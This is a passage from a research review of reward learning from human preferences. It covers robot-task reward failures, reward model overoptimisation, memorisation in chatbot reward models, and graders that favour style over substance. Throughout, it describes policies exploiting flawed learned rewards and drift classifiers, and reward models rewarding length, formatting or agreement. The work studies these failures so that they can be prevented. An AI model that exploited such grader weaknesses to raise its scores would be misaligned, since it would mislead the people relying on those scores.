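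To test the effect of hidden features, the researchers withheld all information about the food in Feeding. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when all the relevant features were available. (The success rate in the main experiment was 60 per cent, so the result for Feeding evidently depends heavily on the set-up.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time even though it could not observe the food either, so the missing information had damaged the learned reward rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

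Reward learning went wrong on the Itch Scratching task even with perfect verdicts, no distractors, more data and larger networks. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and does not press too hard. The network received all the information needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine it. Performance rose sharply after one number indicating whether a scratch had occurred was added to the network's inputs.

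### How the researchers diagnosed the wrong rewards

The policies' behavior showed that something was wrong, so Tien and colleagues computed saliency maps to find the cause. These maps show how much the learned reward would change if each input rose slightly at a given moment. In Feeding, the map for the gap between spoon and mouth stayed positive throughout, whereas under a correct reward it would have changed sign when the spoon passed the mouth.

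The technique came from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), which found that learned rewards often depend on incidental aspects of the environment, but also that existing interpretability methods often pick up irrelevant changes in the reward. A saliency map alone is therefore weak evidence. In Reacher, removing the distractors provides a check on the map, because the policy improved without these suspect inputs.

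A second tool, EPIC, measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. For one pair of Feeding models, the reward learned from noisy verdicts was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect verdicts when measured on the states in the comparisons (0.136 against 0.165). It was farther away when measured on the states visited during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). This difference explains why held-out tests did not reveal the problem, but calculating it requires the true reward, which nobody has for medical answers.

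The researchers could estimate drift without the true reward by training a classifier to distinguish states in the comparisons from states the policy visited. When they hid the food information, estimated drift rose from 4.7 to 45.7. But drift doesn't track errors reliably, and using it as a penalty during policy training worsened the results, apparently because the policy exploited the classifier too.

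### Whether more comparisons helped

Tien and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 780 and 7,140 comparisons. In Feeding, the success rate rose with more data, from 6 to 44 and then 60 per cent, though the policy's true reward remained negative. In Itch Scratching, success stayed near zero at every dataset size. In Reacher, held-out accuracy rose from 93.9 per cent with the smallest dataset to 96.6 per cent with the largest, while the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

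All 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 trajectories by versions of one expert, so adding more pairs gave little evidence about behaviour unlike the expert's. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers collected verdicts on the policy's own trajectories, ten at a time for 50 rounds. The policy still performed poorly, even though these verdicts should have exposed the errors directly.

HalfCheetah, a running task, was an exception. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward roughly matched the true one, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. But in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) produced a failure in the same environment. They collected comparisons while a first policy was learning, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. With the same number of comparisons, giving the first policy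 more practice between rounds improved its performance but worsened that of the new policies. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data had become concentrated on good behaviour, leaving the reward model with little information about the poor behaviour with which a new policy begins. If so, even a simple reward is hard to learn from comparisons that cover too narrow a range of behaviour.

### Choosing comparisons better, or adding a reason

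If coverage is the problem, one remedy is to choose comparisons more carefully. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried this with a fixed set of trajectories and no way to collect more. They built six grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In some, an agent has to reach a goal cell while carrying a glass of water that ripples when it moves. The water becomes calm when the agent stops at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

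The IMPEC method keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's weights and picks the stored trajectory whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about them. The judge places that trajectory in a single ordered list, from which the method derives a verdict on every pair. In the water task, a trajectory that stops short of the goal would be especially informative.

On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's policies scored an average of 17.7 after 300 queries, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning after the same number. The ordinary method's average was low mainly because some runs learned the wrong goal entirely. It needed about ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC.

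The statistical evidence is weak. The main results come from five runs per task, and only one of the six comparisons with the ordinary method has a p-value below 0.05. In a separate test, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 ordinary runs (p = 0.08). No method did well on a task that required the agent to find the right door. The simulated judge made few mistakes, but an error in the ordered list could spread to many of the verdicts derived from it. Careful selection also cannot help if every stored trajectory contains the same misleading association.

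In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave a reward model reasons as well as verdicts. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same colour in the training data for a given task. In the picking task, a reward model trained on verdicts alone was 98 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, but 54 per cent accurate after the researchers swapped the colours. The accuracy of a version that used camera images fell from 83 to 17 per cent, so that version was mostly choosing by colour.

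The new method adds a sentence to each verdict giving the reason for it, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the sentence into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. Training then makes the part of the score along that direction account for the verdict and pushes the rest to be equal for both trajectories. For the model that did not use images, this raised accuracy on colour-swapped picking to 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. A simpler method, which only added a second loss for the reason, reached 62 per cent. Adding more comparisons improved the models trained with other methods only marginally.

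These reasons were synthetic and all true. Experiments with them show that a correct reason can provide information that verdicts lack, and that the way training uses the reason matters. They don't show how well the method would work when a cardiologist gives a reason such as "more thorough".

### From small networks to language models

Tien and colleagues' network for Reacher had only about 10,000 weights and started from random values. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the closest equivalent with pretrained language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its scores served as the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. As optimisation raised a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

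Pretraining therefore doesn't remove the basic failure. A penalty on drift didn't help much either, since it had about the same effect as stopping early. But more comparisons generally helped once there were more than about 2,000, and larger reward models also gave better results. These trends were more regular than in the robot tasks. The judge in this experiment belonged to the same model family as the reward models trained on its comparisons, so its preferences may have been easier to learn than a physician's.

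Pretraining also changes which errors are likely. It may supply features like the scratch indicator. A language model that already represents whether an answer warns of bleeding does not have to learn that feature from verdicts. But pretraining can also favour the wrong feature. Christian and colleagues found the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any preference training. Tien and colleagues' results show that a reward model can learn a wrong feature instead of the right one, but not which feature a pretrained model will learn.

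Combining several reward models has worked less well for language models than in a small grid task. In the grid task, McKinney and colleagues eliminated the failures of newly trained policies by averaging five reward models, whose errors on unfamiliar states partly cancelled out. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models also helped with language models, especially when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs, but all of the reward models shared some errors. Policies trained for summary quality still wrote overlong summaries, and policies trained for helpfulness still relied on stock answer formats.

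Real comparisons also come from many judges, who may choose the questions whose answers they compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer them because of their medical training. If the dataset doesn't record who asked, a reward model can learn to score jargon highly in general, even in an answer to a worried patient. The simulated tasks used the same judge for every pair, so they could not have produced this error.

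## What reward models memorise and what transfers to new preference data

Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model many times on different parts of each of two datasets of comparisons by ordinary chatbot users, to see which pairs it ranked correctly only after training on them. For those pairs, what the model learned from the other pairs was not enough to predict the verdict. This test does not require knowing the true reward, which researchers know in simulations but not for real comparisons.

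### Counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between two probabilities. Training success is the average probability that reward models give to a pair's recorded verdict when the pair was in their training data. Held-out success is the same average for models that never trained on the pair. For pair i:

$$\mathrm{CM}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid i \in \text{training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid i \notin \text{training data}\big]$$

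If a pair's training success is 0.95 and its held-out success is 0.40, its counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.55. A pair with values of 0.95 and 0.90 scores only 0.05, but so does a pair with 0.30 and 0.25, which the models usually get wrong whether or not they have seen it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analysed training success and held-out success separately.

To estimate these averages, they trained 25 reward models per dataset, each on a different subset. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. Each subset included either all of a user's pairs or none of them, so a model trained without a given pair had no data on that user's tastes.

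PRISM, one of the two datasets, has about 57,900 pairs from roughly 1,400 users. Up to four of 21 language models answered a user's opening message, and the user rated each answer from 1 to 100. The winning model then wrote both answers at every later turn. The other dataset, Community, has about 137,000 English-language pairs from some 770 users in India and the United States. A single language model wrote four answers to each message, and the user picked the best. In both datasets, people judged answers to their own questions and were not selected for expertise.

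The reward models started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After three passes through the data, they reached 63 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs for PRISM and 69 per cent for Community. Accuracy was 2 or 3 points higher after one pass, but the researchers trained for three to study memorisation.

Automated tools then annotated each answer with 84 features. Nine measured length and complexity, 28 covered emotion, 23 covered the type of speech act, and 16 covered behaviours such as complying, refusing or adding a disclaimer. The other eight covered politeness, sycophancy and how human the answer made the model sound. The datasets also recorded details such as which model had written an answer and the user's education. A small neural network learned to predict each pair's training success, held-out success and memorisation from the features and these details. Shapley values,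 which divide a prediction among its inputs, gave each feature's contribution. The table shows the average size of the contribution for the most important groups of features.

| Dataset | Group of features | Training success | Held-out success | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM | Gap between the user's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
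| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PRISM | Compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community | Estimated strength of preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community | User's background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

These are associations from a regression that explained between a third and two thirds of the variation, depending on the dataset and the quantity predicted. Verhoeven and colleagues say the associations are not causal estimates of how the reward models work.

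### Memorising the easy pairs

In PRISM, success on training pairs rose steadily with the gap between the user's two ratings, while success on held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. This is surprising because someone who rates one answer 95 and the other 10 presumably has an obvious reason, and a model that had learned the common reasons should usually rank such a pair correctly without having seen it. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would apply general rules to the obvious pairs and memorise the close or controversial ones. Theirs did the opposite, apparently because widening the score gap on a pair the model already ranks correctly is a safe way to lower the loss.

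Part of this pattern may come from the training method. For PRISM, the loss included the gap between the user's ratings, and the researchers cite an earlier finding that such a term helps with clearly separable pairs and hurts with similar ones. Strength of preference also mattered for Community, where they had no ratings to use in this way. But they had to estimate that strength from prompts that several users had seen, and users received a ready-made prompt only about 2 per cent of the time.

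A wide gap may also reflect a strong personal taste, or a habit of using the whole scale. A reward model that had learned every reason users share still couldn't predict how strongly a new user feels. So the weak link between ratings and held-out success doesn't show that the models failed to learn the reasons most users share.

### Who wrote the answer and who judged it

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have picked up on style or on differences in quality. They consistently scored some language models' answers higher than others. When a user preferred an answer from a low-scoring language model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they had not.

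The reward models ranked the 21 language models that wrote the answers much as the users did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. Verhoeven and colleagues treat authorship as an artefact of the dataset from which little can be learned about human preference in general. But some language models do write better answers than others, so a reward model that judged content perfectly would also rank them in roughly this order. It would also fail to predict the user's choice when the user preferred the worse answer.

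Pairs in which one model wrote both answers partly test for reliance on authorship, because authorship cannot help distinguish the answers. Success was lower on those pairs, especially in training, which is consistent with such reliance. But two answers from the same model are often similar, which makes the choice harder for any judge. A cleaner test would leave some authors out of the training data entirely, as Verhoeven and colleagues recommend for building benchmarks.

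The same problem could arise with expert data. If physicians compare a strong model's answers with a weak model's and usually prefer the strong model's because the facts are right, a reward model can predict their verdicts from the strong model's phrasing. A reward model that did this would be of little use for training a policy, because the policy's candidate answers all come from one model.

One model wrote every response in Community, so authorship could not matter, but the user's education did. Held-out success was much lower for people with at most secondary education, who supplied about 22 per cent of the pairs. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, and concluded that the reward models were memorising a trait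 of these users, which the models could only have inferred from the users' prompts and choices.

The evidence for a shortcut seems weaker here than for authorship. Belonging to the group also lowered training success, though by less. One would expect this if these users chose less consistently than others, or wanted different things from answers to similar prompts. A reward model that has no information about the user will fit a minority's verdicts badly even if it has learned the majority's reasons correctly.

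### Length and compliance

In PRISM, length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to held-out success as to training success. Models tended to get a pair right without having trained on it when the preferred answer was longer and more complex than the other, but tended to need training on the pair when the preferred answer was shorter. They also readily predicted that a user would prefer an answer that did what the prompt asked, but had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred a refusal.

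The researchers checked these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features from a larger set, which people can try to describe in words. In the PRISM pairs with the most memorisation, the preferred answers were typically brief, sometimes a single word. The pairs on which a model had middling success, whether or not they were in its training data, often concerned politically charged topics. Users with different politics would disagree about such pairs, so a model could not do better.

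Verhoeven and colleagues describe the models' use of length and compliance as overgeneralisation. Their results show that the models used these features, but not that they used them too much. Suppose users prefer the longer answer in 60 pairs out of 100, and a model has learned nothing else that predicts their choices. Its best strategy is to pick the longer answer every time, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. If it later trains on the 40 exceptions, it can only memorise them. A model that weighted length correctly as a predictor would therefore show the same pattern. Length would still be a shortcut, since length is not what made most of those answers better.

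Length also had a less consistent influence in Community, where individual measures of length had weak effects, sometimes in opposite directions. In both datasets, the models did worse on held-out comparisons when only the preferred answer unquestioningly accepted the user's framing of the question. They had therefore not learned to reward that form of agreement as much as users did, which goes against a common worry about sycophancy.

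All of these results come from small reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and found that the same groups of features mattered. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. Results at either size are weak evidence about the far larger models that developers now use to build reward models.

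### Accuracy on other preference datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues tested each reward model only on the dataset it was trained on. Le and colleagues tested models zero-shot across datasets, meaning that the model received no training on the new dataset.

They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless record simple human choices between two answers. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators per pair, and UltraFeedback's verdicts come from GPT-4 ratings. In PKU-SafeRLHF the preferred answer is the safer one, while RAIL applies several criteria for responsible AI. Preferred answers also differ in length, averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

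Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from half of a dataset and labels the other half, and a larger model then learns from those labels. The method stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on HelpSteer3 was 75.7 per cent accurate on held-out pairs but only 54.4 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50.

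The poor labels were not the main cause. The researchers also trained the large model on the original labels, with these results (accuracy in per cent):

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
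|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

Comparing a model's scores across a row of the table overstates the loss from transfer. The model trained on HelpSteer3 drops 18 points when it moves to Anthropic Helpful, but even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6 per cent there. So about 7 points of the drop reflect a harder test, and about 12 come from having trained on other data. Across all the zero-shot tests and both model families, Llama and Qwen, training on other data lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points. Replacing the original labels with those of a small model lowered them by only another 1.2.

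### A shortcut or a different standard

Length probably does not explain the drops in accuracy between the helpfulness datasets. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59 per cent of pairs in Anthropic Helpful and 56 per cent in each of the other two, so a reward model that judged only by length would do about equally badly on all three and lose little accuracy when moved between them. A model could still rely partly on length in every cell of the helpfulness table, and the accuracies would not show it.

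The harmlessness results are easier to interpret because the losses run mostly in one direction. Models trained on Anthropic Harmless or RAIL predicted the verdicts in PKU-SafeRLHF better than a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, so the people or procedures behind those datasets must have agreed about most of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Yet the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did about 8 points worse on Anthropic Harmless, and 10 points worse on RAIL, than the models trained on those datasets. The PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons probably taught the model too little, either because a cruder rule was enough to predict them or because they covered too few kinds of case. A general difference in standards would not easily explain a loss in only one direction. This isn't conclusive, because judges could agree on clear-cut pairs in one dataset and still disagree on subtler ones in another.

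A reward model trained on either HelpSteer3 or Anthropic Helpful scores about 12 points lower when tested on the other, as one would expect if the two datasets' annotators wanted partly different things.

In SEAM, one of the study's training methods, the large pretrained model writes rationales based on general principles, and the small model uses them in choosing labels. With HelpSteer3 as the source dataset, SEAM produced the model that was least accurate on HelpSteer3 and most accurate on Anthropic Helpful, for both Llama and Qwen. The Qwen version scored 64.2 per cent on HelpSteer3 and 67.6 on Anthropic Helpful, while the version trained on the original labels scored 79.2 and 58.4. Learning HelpSteer3's verdicts well seems to have made the model worse at predicting the choices of Anthropic Helpful's annotators. That could be because the two groups of annotators had different priorities,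 or because the model had learned shortcuts that work only in HelpSteer3.

Separating these explanations would require showing the same pairs to both groups of annotators. Suppose HelpSteer3's annotators would agree with the recorded verdict on 65 per cent of the Anthropic Helpful pairs. A perfect model of those annotators would then score 65 per cent, and the observed 61 per cent would be a small shortfall. If they would agree on 90 per cent, the same score would be strong evidence that the model had not learned their reasons. The six datasets contain no pairs judged by both groups. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, answer styles and labelling policies changed at once, and that their experiments cannot show how much each contributed.

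They do provide evidence, though, that different standards do not fully explain the shortfall. Their own method, ANCHOR, penalises large changes to a model's pretrained internal representations. Compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, it reduced the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points and raised average accuracy on the source datasets by about a point. If ordinary training lost accuracy on new datasets only because it had faithfully learned the source judges' standards, a change that improved transfer should not have improved source accuracy too. The gains are small, however, and the anchored Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 still did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small model that had labelled its training data. Other methods aim to remove particular shortcuts directly.

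Whatever its cause, the loss makes a reward model worse at selecting answers. A weak-to-strong model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers 54 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when trained on HelpSteer3 and 44 per cent when trained on Anthropic Helpful.

### Grading steps in mathematics

A valid step in mathematics is valid no matter who wrote it, so if a reward model performs worse on new solutions, the cause can't be a change in what judges want. A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than the whole answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a prominent example, works well on the output of standard mathematics models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the version with 7 billion parameters chose among eight solutions by such a model, average accuracy was 67.6 per cent, compared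 with 64.2 for an earlier grader of the same size.

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, also tested the grader on reasoning models, which explore and check their work at length in writing before they answer. At each step the language model proposed five continuations, the grader scored them, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution. On three mathematics benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of four standard models by as much as 70 to 75 per cent in relative terms. A relative gain of 75 per cent would take a model from 20 to 35 per cent correct. The three reasoning models gained nothing, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 14 per cent.

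The absence of a gain is not very informative, because reasoning models already check their own work, which leaves a grader less to add. A fall in accuracy is more informative, because it means the grader chose worse than the model did unassisted. But a shortcut may not be the cause. The experiment treated every double line break as the end of a step, and in a reasoning model's text such a step may be a doubt or a false start that leads to the right answer later. A grader that correctly rates the step as weak could therefore lower accuracy by discarding it.

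To find the cause, Dontsov and colleagues first trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict the grader's final score from the activity in each of its 28 layers. For standard models' solutions, the probes succeeded only in the second half of the layers. For reasoning models' solutions, they explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in scores at the second layer. Early layers mostly carry information about individual tokens, so this result suggests that something simple about the text accounts for much of the score. But the probes predicted scores across thousands of different steps, whereas the grader had to choose among five versions of the same step. A surface feature could explain why some kinds of step score higher than others yet have little effect on that choice.

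The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the grader, with 32,768 features per layer. They found 50 features at layer 15 that were consistently more active on reasoning models' text than on standard solutions. Ten responded to mathematical content or to how mathematical arguments are set out. The other 40 responded to formatting such as white space, punctuation and unusual characters. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the grader has learned to detect style rather than evaluate mathematics.

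The 80 per cent figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It describes 50 features that the researchers selected because they distinguish reasoning models' text from other text, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between the two. It doesn't measure how many of the grader's features overall respond to formatting, or how much of the score depends on it. The argument also relies on when the features are active, but a feature can be active without affecting the score. Switching off the 40 formatting features and grading the same steps again would test this directly. The study covers one grader, and the researchers acknowledge that describing features in words is partly subjective.

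*Reward Under Attack* tests several leading graders of this kind and reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes its grade, which is a reason to doubt that formatting drives their scores. It also reports that the graders often fail to detect deliberately corrupted reasoning. Such graders may fail to check the logic without being especially sensitive to presentation.

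## Deleting the question, editing the answer and training against shortcuts

Dontsov and colleagues identified which features were active inside a mathematics grader, but not whether those features changed its scores. An intervention, which edits one feature and leaves the rest alone, can show whether that feature affects the score. Preference data alone can't always show this, as *RRM* (2024) points out.

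*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of an intervention. A reward model scored a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the statement wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised it to 4.66. The researchers chose this example to make a point, so it is little evidence of how often such edits have these effects.

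An edit that barely changes the score is often easier to interpret than one that changes it more. If swapping the two terms hardly changes the score, the model wasn't relying much on the difference between them, at least in that sentence. But if adding a phrase raises the score, the cause could be the extra length, the claim the phrase adds or the more polished ending.

### Grading solutions without the question

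In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to the question itself. They used four mathematics graders, two from the Skywork family and two built on Llama, all trained on labels of correctness rather than on expert comparisons. A language model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers compared each grader's score for the full input with its score after one change. They deleted the question, swapped it for one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also tried cutting the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

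For the Skywork grader in the main analysis, deleting the question changed the scores least, and keeping only the final answer changed them most. Deleting the question also had the least effect on how the grader ranked different solutions to the same problem.

The researchers then had the graders choose the best of several solutions. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics tests. The Skywork grader chose among 16 solutions from a strong mathematics model, and the Llama graders chose among eight solutions from a much weaker general model.

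| What the grader received | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, scoring whole solutions | Llama, scoring steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader used | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the solution missing | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the solution missing | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
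| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the graders still produced between 71 and 81 per cent of the improvement they had produced with it. A grader cannot check a solution against a question it has not been given, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. This is strong evidence against one reason the graders might have learned, that the chosen solution answers the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that these graders assess whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem.

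Even an excellent grader may rarely need the question, though, because solutions often restate its details. Suppose the question asks for the cost of four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook at 5 dollars. A typical solution multiplies 4 × 3 to get 12 dollars for the pens, then adds 5 for the notebook to get 17. A grader could reconstruct the question from this and check the arithmetic. It would need the question only to catch a solution that misread it, for example by correctly calculating the price of six pens instead of four. If most wrong solutions contain a visible error instead, deleting the question would barely reduce the grader's accuracy. Xu and colleagues did not separate solutions that restate the question from those that don't.

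The other changes to the question also count against the idea that the graders ignore it. When given a question from another problem, the Llama graders did no better than no grader at all. A grader that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions as before, while a perfect grader would have had no basis for choosing because every solution would be wrong. Replacing the numbers in the question moved the Skywork grader's scores even more than swapping questions did, especially on simple word problems. A competent grader's scores should also move, because a correct solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one. However, the researchers report only the size of these shifts, so it isn't clear whether the scores fell when they should have.

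The Llama results are also less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. For the grader that scores whole solutions, removing the question hurt performance about as much as removing half of the solution. The safest conclusion is that these graders use the question when it is present but keep much of their performance without it.

The same complication would affect a medical version of the test. In the warfarin example, answer A mentions warfarin and answer B, which recommends ibuprofen with food, does not. Deleting the question would leave the patient's medication visible in A, so a reward model could still give A credit for the warning. A better test would keep B the same and change the question so that the patient takes no blood thinner. B would then be much more reasonable, and a model that had learned the justifying reason should give B a higher score.

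### Crossing substance with style in RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of answers whose content and style are varied separately. Earlier tests often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write both answers in most pairs. For general questions, they inserted factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used automatic checks to pick a correct and an incorrect one. In the safety pairs, the right answer either refuses a harmful request or helps with one that only sounds harmful.

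GPT-4o then rewrote each answer, which gave three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "Normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Hard" ones.

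A reward model that judged only by elaborateness would get 100 per cent on Easy, 0 on Hard and about 50 on Normal, where it would have to guess. One that judged only by content would score about the same on all three. An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish these two models if the better answers in it are also the more elaborate ones.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 89.0 on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. The Hard score is worse than guessing, but the model used content as well as style. If it had judged by style alone, its Easy and Hard scores would add up to 100 instead of 135.6. On Hard comparisons in mathematics and code, where the content differences are subtler, it scored 28.4 and 30.7.

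The three scores need to be read together because a high Hard score can also come from a shortcut. Among the 20 models with the best averages, the one with the highest Hard score (69.4) scored only 57.5 on Easy, apparently because it favoured plainer answers.

Scoring different qualities separately did not solve the problem either. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety comparisons, where right and wrong answers differ greatly. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

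RM-Bench has weaknesses as a test of reasons. The short answers to general questions average 40 tokens, while the detailed correct ones average 351, so they differ in information as well as style. A reader might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one small error to a correct sentence that leaves out most of what they wanted to know. The annotators checked whether answers were correct but did not say which they would choose. The Normal comparisons avoid this problem, so they are the best evidence that a model responds to content.

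Liu and colleagues also compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of policies trained with four of the reward models, and found a correlation of 0.55 across several tasks (p = 0.07). The correlation for an older test, RewardBench, was 0.21. With only four reward models, the evidence is suggestive at most.

### DynaCF

Verhoeven and colleagues' results suggest that reward models pick up such habits from ordinary preference data. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this during training by using edits to find the comparisons where a model seems to rely on presentation.

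Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each preferred answer. They remove formatting, filler, repetition and overconfident phrasing, and shorten the answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. The rules for mathematics and code are stricter, to preserve equations, numbers and working code. The method then discards any edited version that shares too few words with the original.

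During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions. Let m be the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and m′ the lead after an edit. The sensitivity s of a pair is the average size of the change, plus a penalty for edited versions that lose to the rejected answer:

$$s = \text{average of } |m - m'| \;+\; \mu \times (\text{share of edits with } m' < 0)$$

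The pair's loss is then multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

If removing the headings from the preferred answer reduces its lead from 1.5 to 1.1, s is 0.4 and the pair's weight is 0.6. If the lead falls to 0.5, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1, even though the preferred answer still scores higher. The method applies no weights during the first 5 per cent of training, then recalculates them as the model changes.

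The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, with and without DynaCF, and tested them on RM-Bench. The last column is the difference between the Easy and Hard scores, a rough measure of how much the model relies on style.

| Model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
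| 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 36.0 |

The rise in Normal accuracy is encouraging because the styles match in those comparisons, so less reliance on style cannot by itself decide them. The models must have become slightly better at telling right content from wrong. But most of the difference between Easy and Hard remains, and on Hard comparisons the smaller model only reached the level of guessing. (Methods that train on written reasons, discussed later, also report gains on RM-Bench.)

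When the researchers calculated sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model's Hard score fell to 38.5, lower than with ordinary training. They explain that an untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts the method is meant to detect. Adding the edited answers as training pairs also made results slightly worse.

The formula penalises every edited version that loses to the rejected answer, even if the original was already losing. Suppose a model relies on length, and a cardiologist prefers a short, sound answer to a long, unsound one. The model ranks this pair wrongly before and after any edit, so the pair loses weight, even though it could teach the model to stop relying on length. But the penalty may also help by reducing the influence of mislabelled pairs. The experiments don't separate these effects.

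Reweighting also cannot supply information that the comparisons lack. In the earlier example of soundness and length, giving every training pair less weight would leave the same set of solutions. DynaCF can help only if the data also contain comparisons in which the shortcut and the reason would lead to different verdicts.

### The kernel method

Ye and colleagues instead start from a list of suspected shortcuts. They call their method PRISM, but it is unrelated to the PRISM dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues used, so "the kernel method" is a clearer name.

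The method first measures each suspected shortcut in every answer. Length is a count of characters, and lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total. For qualities such as sycophancy and tone, GPT-4o rates the answer from 0 to 10. For each feature, a function called a kernel then converts the difference between two answers into a similarity, which is 1 if their values are the same and approaches 0 as the difference grows. The weighted average of these similarities is the pair's K.

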